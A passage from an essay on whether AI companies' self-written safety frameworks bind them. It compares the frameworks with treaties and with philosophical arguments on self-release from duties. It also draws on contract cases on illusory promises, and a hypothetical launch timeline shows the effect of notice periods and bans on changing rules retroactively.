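| Limit | Four years, or eight with extensions | What the emergency strictly requires | Permanent unless the state rejoins | No end date | Permanent unless amended again |
| Price | Compensation or retaliation, sometimes delayed | Challenges from courts and voters | Fewer agreements with other members | Criticism | Criticism and lost trust |
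| Untouchable core | None, though import quotas have a normal minimum | Life, freedom from torture and slavery, and some other rights | None within the treaty | None; safeguards must stay above the rival's | None |

Treaties differ from safety frameworks mainly in that treaty parties owe duties to each other, while each AI company writes its own framework. When the United States lost the steel case, it could not rewrite the Agreement on Safeguards, and the European Union had a right to respond. An AI company that loosens its framework does not deprive other companies of anything they were owed. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised similar things, but the commitments give none of them a right to compensation if another weakens its safeguards.

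Even if AI companies owed duties to each other, retaliation might not work. In a trade dispute, the European Union could threaten American exporters, who would press their government to give way. But an AI company that answered a rival's weaker safeguards by weakening its own would mostly endanger the public. Human rights treaties have the same problem, because a government cannot usefully punish torture abroad by torturing people at home. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that states rarely challenged each other's derogations. Most challenges came from individuals or from routine reviews by international bodies.

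Drafters of safety frameworks can therefore learn more from human rights treaties than from trade agreements. In the British case, the detainees could bring the challenge themselves, whereas under SB 53 only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A wider right to sue would be harder to design for AI, because millions of people might each face a tiny increase in risk, and companies would worry about frivolous cases. A legislature could instead give the right to sue to a few bodies, such as an independent auditor or a public health agency.

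A company could also list commitments that it can never suspend. The best candidates are safeguards it would have no good reason to drop even if a rival were reckless, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and telling the board the results. Neither would prevent the company from responding to a real emergency. But a company that can amend its framework alone can also remove commitments from the list. Britain could leave the European Convention, but it would need the other members' agreement to remove the ban on torture from the list in Article 15 of rights that can't be suspended.

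## Whether a commitment its maker can waive or rewrite binds at all

Since an AI company can delete any promise from its own safety framework, it is tempting to conclude that the company never bound itself to anything. The argument has two premises:

1. To be bound by a rule is to lack the power to release oneself from it.
2. A company that can waive or rewrite its framework alone keeps that power.

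If both premises are true, the framework does not bind the company. Both are too simple, but the conclusion is close to the truth when a company rewrites a rule just before the rule would have delayed a launch.

### The argument from self-release

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651; Renascence Editions online) that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". He was writing about the sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws. Because the sovereign can repeal any law that becomes a nuisance, Hobbes thought the sovereign was free of it even before repealing it.

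Hobbes went further in the following chapter, arguing that when a sovereign orders something an earlier law forbids, the order repeals the law for that one act. If the same were true of companies, a chief executive who launched a model in defiance of the framework would be amending it for that launch, and no override could be a breach.

The philosopher Marcus Singer applied similar reasoning to private morality in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* lists his three premises: a duty owed to someone gives that person a right, whoever holds the right can give it up and so cancel the duty, and people cannot release themselves from a duty. If Ann owes Ben $5, only Ben can cancel the debt. If Ann owed the $5 to herself, she could cancel it whenever she preferred to keep the money, so Singer concluded that she never owed it.

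Singer thought that people who promise themselves they will exercise more are only expressing their determination. By the same reasoning, a safety framework is a statement of what the company currently intends to do, which is roughly how Zvi Mowshowitz described Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite.

### Bound until released

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Hobbes that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still bound by it until the repeal. Muñoz defends this reply in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* with everyday examples, such as a student who may drop a course at any time but still has to attend until they sign the form.

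Muñoz also translates Hobbes's claim into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as ◊◊p → ◊p, where ◊p means that p is permissible. This means that if it is permissible to make something permissible, it is already permissible. Muñoz gives a counterexample in which the law bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exemption. Someone who has not petitioned may do so, and could bake a cake once exempt, but may not bake one today. Similarly, a board that is free to amend its framework, and could launch a model afterwards, may not launch it under the existing text.

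This defeats the first premise as it stands, but Muñoz concedes that a law against littering gives Hobbes's sovereign no reason not to litter, only a reason not to litter before changing the law. Similarly, a framework that a board can easily amend may give the board a reason to amend it before launching a model, but no reason to hold the model back. People whom the model might harm gain little from the board amending the framework first.

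Another philosopher, Paul Schofield, compares someone with a duty they can waive to a detainee who holds the keys to the handcuffs. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, answers that the detainee is still restrained until they use the keys, and that releasing oneself from a duty can be much harder than turning a key. In an example Schaab borrows from Yuliya Kanygina, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado is still bound by his duty not to harm himself, while a leading scientist who does the same after carefully weighing the risk against the possible discovery has waived that duty.

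By that standard, a board that loosened a rule after studying new evidence might release the company from it, but a board rushing to meet a launch date might not. The idea is attractive, but it requires someone who can judge that a release from the commitment has failed. The student might be able to judge this by conscience, but under current frameworks nobody can declare a company's amendment invalid because the board had bad reasons for it. Regulators can challenge a misleading explanation, but the new rule still applies.

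It seems better to treat being bound as a matter of degree. A rule constrains its maker more if release from it requires time, good reasons or someone else's agreement.

### Who can release the company

The second premise treats the company as a single person, but a company's parts have different powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Rousseau agreed that the sovereign cannot owe duties to itself, but argued that a citizen can owe duties to the sovereign, because each citizen is only part of it and cannot repeal the law alone. Likewise, an employee can owe duties to the company under a framework that only the board can amend.

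OpenAI's CEO comes close to being Hobbes's sovereign, with the power both to approve a launch and to change the Preparedness Framework, though the board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic's CEO needs the board's approval to amend its framework, and so is bound in a way that the board is not.

That difference matters only if the Board would sometimes refuse. Muñoz imagines promising a friend a ride home from the airport, knowing that the friend will release him if he asks. He argues that the promise gives him no reason to drive there, only a reason not to stay at home without asking. Schaab disagrees, arguing that the duty to drive disappears only if Muñoz asks, so he breaks his promise if he neither calls nor turns up. A board that approves every amendment the CEO proposes is like this friend, but the CEO must still ask for its approval.

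The second premise has a further problem. Hobbes was writing about someone bound only to himself, and on Singer's account the power of release belongs to whoever holds the right. So if a company made its commitment to the public, its board cannot cancel it just by changing the document. It is also unclear who could release the company on the public's behalf. In an example by Daniel Kading, which Muñoz discusses, a promise to someone who then dies still holds, although nobody is left to grant a release.

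Some duties do not depend on a promise. Most defenders of duties to oneself say that people cannot waive these duties, because the duties come from something people cannot change at will, such as their capacity to suffer. A company's duty not to expose other people to catastrophic risk is much less controversial than duties to oneself, and it does not come from the company's safety framework. If the company amends the framework to remove its promise to use a particular safeguard, it still has the same reasons for needing one.

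A sceptic can fairly answer the point about promises to the public by noting that companies have always said they may amend their frameworks, so perhaps they promised only to follow the text until they changed it. In ordinary contract disputes, courts have had to decide whether that amounts to a promise, and their answers are useful here even if no framework is a contract.

### Illusory promises

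Someone who says "I will paint your house next week unless I decide not to" is still free to paint it or not. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. According to an older treatise, in Chest of Books' *Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a promise is illusory only if the promisor's option is unlimited, so keeping some choice does not make it illusory.

Section 77 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, covers promises that let the promisor choose between alternatives. Such a promise normally counts as giving something in exchange only if each alternative would count on its own. It can also count if, before the promisor chooses, events might eliminate the alternatives that would not.

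A company that can amend its framework at any moment can either meet the required safeguards or rewrite the requirement. Nobody would bargain for a promise to rewrite the requirement. But if the company had to give notice before rewriting it, a model might reach the threshold before the notice period ended. The company would then have to meet the safeguards or delay the launch.

Texas courts have considered several cases in which a company promised to settle disputes by arbitration rather than in court, but kept the power to change the arrangement. In *In re Halliburton Company* (2002, available on FindLaw), James Myers, a welding foreman, had sued over a demotion. He argued that Halliburton's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could amend or end its programme. The state supreme court disagreed, because Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme,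 and neither ending nor amending it could affect a dispute the company already knew about.

The Supreme Court of Texas reached a similar conclusion twenty years later in *In re Whataburger Restaurants LLC* (2022). Yvonne Cardwell, a dishwasher, said a heavy object had fallen on her head at work. Whataburger's arbitration policy required 30 days' written notice of any change and barred the company from changing it alone once the events behind a dispute had happened. The policy was part of an employee handbook, most of which Whataburger could change "at any time with or without notice". The court held that this freedom did not extend to the arbitration policy, so the company's promise to arbitrate was real.

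By contrast, the Fifth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, held that another company's arbitration clause was illusory. Disputing's *Fifth Circuit Holds Arbitration Provision Illusory and Unenforceable* explains that one part of the agreement provided for 30 days' notice of amendments, but another part, which prevailed in any conflict, made them binding "upon notice". Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which guarantees about as little warning.

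The example of the invented company shows how much these protections could matter. The company learns on June 1 that its model needs better security and expects to have it ready on August 1, but it plans to launch on June 22.

| Limit on loosening the rule | Earliest launch if the board acts on June 1 |
|---|---|
| None | June 22 |
| Ten days' notice | June 22 |
| 30 days' notice | July 1 |
| 61 days' notice | August 1, when the security is ready anyway |
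| No looser rule for a model already in testing | August 1 |

A 30-day notice requirement would delay the launch by nine days but still let the company sell the model for a month without the required security. The ban on retroactive changes does more than this, and it would still work if the security were delayed until November.

A bar on loosening a safety rule after a problem arises would be harder to apply to AI than to a workplace accident, which happens on a particular day. Nobody can say exactly when a model became dangerous, and the company might loosen the rule when it suspected a problem but had not confirmed it. The bar should therefore apply from an event with a clear date, such as the start of the model's training.

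### Five senses of binding

A commitment that a company can revoke may still bind in several senses, and one can hold without the others.

- **It governs until changed.** This is Cohen's sense. The company has to follow the old rule for as long as it is in the text.
- **It binds staff though not the board.** An engineer cannot skip a required test because the board could have abolished it.
- **It fixes a procedure for release.** The board can change the procedure too, but has to use the existing one to do so.
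- **It makes departure visible and costly.** The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah doubted that a secret vow to oneself could create an obligation, partly because people can break one without anyone criticising them. A published framework is different, although the price of breaking it may be too low to change the company's decision.
- **It creates expectations that others reasonably rely on.** A researcher may have taken a job because of the commitment. The company may owe that person something even if it followed the amendment procedure perfectly, especially if its staff had described the rule as firm.

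The invented company could reach June 22 without the required security in at least three ways. In the first, its board announces the previous June that a looser standard will apply a year later. In the second, the board approves and publishes the looser standard on June 21. In the third, the chief executive ignores the rule and tells nobody outside the company.

| Sense of binding | Changed a year ahead | Changed the day before | Ignored silently |
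|---|---|---|---|
| Governs until changed | Yes, for another year of launches | Yes, but not for the launch it would have delayed | No, although the rule is still in force |
| Binds staff | Yes | Yes, with a new rule from June 21 | Yes, for everyone except the chief executive |
| Fixes a procedure | The board follows it | The board follows it | The chief executive bypasses it |
| Visible and costly | Visible, with time for critics to act | Visible, but too late to stop the launch | Only if someone finds out |
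| Reasonable expectations | Most people can adjust | Nobody has time to adjust | People rely on a rule the company has abandoned |

Of the three cases, only the silent launch breaks the framework. It is also the only one that would violate California's SB 53, if that law covered the company. This is a problem for the sceptic, because if the framework did not bind the company, the chief executive could not have broken it, and ignoring the rule would be no worse than changing it openly.

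Hobbes could reply that the launch itself repealed the rule for that one case. But he also held that a law binds only people who can learn of it. A secret repeal creates the opposite problem, because staff and the public would go on following, or relying on, a rule that no longer applied. Companies do not describe their frameworks this way either. Anthropic, for example, has a process for investigating breaches of its policy, which would make little sense if every departure by its leaders were an amendment.

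The sceptic has a much better case against the change on June 21. The board followed its procedure, and the old rule applied until the new one replaced it. But if the board would always change the rule rather than delay a launch, the company would launch the same models on the same dates as a company with no rule. The framework would then bind the company formally but do nothing for safety.

Even so, the public learns from the amendment that the model has weaker security than the company had promised, which it would not learn from the silent launch. Loosening a rule the day before it would have applied does not break the rule, but it gives outsiders a reason to trust the company and its other rules less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kyle Fruh makes a similar point about promises to oneself. Even when people can release themselves easily, doing so may reveal a lack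 of "moral fiber".

A year's notice comes much closer to what people usually mean by a commitment. The old rule would apply to every launch during that year, including any that the company had not foreseen. Employees could leave, and legislators would have time to respond. But a researcher who had joined two years earlier because of the rule could not get those years back, and if the rule was mistaken, the company would have to follow it for another year. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite fell between the two public variants. It took effect on the day of publication, but that was more than eight months before the company announced that it had met a threshold.

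### Flexible promises and unearned trust

Some philosophers think promises are better when people can be released from them. According to the Prindle Institute, Allen Habib argues that release makes promising more flexible, and so lets people make more useful arrangements. Schaab gives the example of someone who promises themselves to save money for a laptop and then gets a pay rise. The reason for saving has gone, so it would be silly to insist on the promise. A framework with no means of release would similarly force a company to keep safeguards against a danger that later tests had ruled out.

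A rigid commitment might also attract few developers. Suppose that only one of ten developers would accept a pause rule that nobody could change, while eight would accept one that their own boards could amend. If each developer later faces one launch that the rule would delay, and the eight keep their word half the time, the flexible rule produces four delays and the rigid rule produces one. Someone who wants fewer dangerous launches should prefer the flexible rule, even though it binds each company less.

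However, this calculation leaves out what companies receive in return for their promises. People may trust the eight developers as if they had accepted the rigid rule. GovAI notes that many people took Anthropic's old pause commitment to be binding, and that the company failed to correct them. If a legislature was ready to make all ten developers delay their launches but held off because eight had already promised to, the flexible promises would have prevented six delays.

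It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without safety frameworks. The frameworks helped shape later laws, so they may have led to some regulation sooner. But legislators might have demanded more than self-written standards if companies had promised less.

The objection is strongest when a company keeps more freedom than it lets people believe. A company can avoid this by saying how each commitment binds, as Whataburger did when it put a protected policy inside a handbook it could otherwise change at will. An AI company could keep the power to amend most of its framework overnight, but state that it will never loosen two or three central safeguards for a model already in training. It should also say what happens if it cannot maintain those safeguards. GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it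 failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

A researcher deciding whether to join the company, or a legislator deciding whether to wait, would then know which rules to count on. A company might reasonably refuse to protect any rule in this way, on the grounds that the future is too uncertain, but it could not then expect legislators to treat its framework as a substitute for a law.
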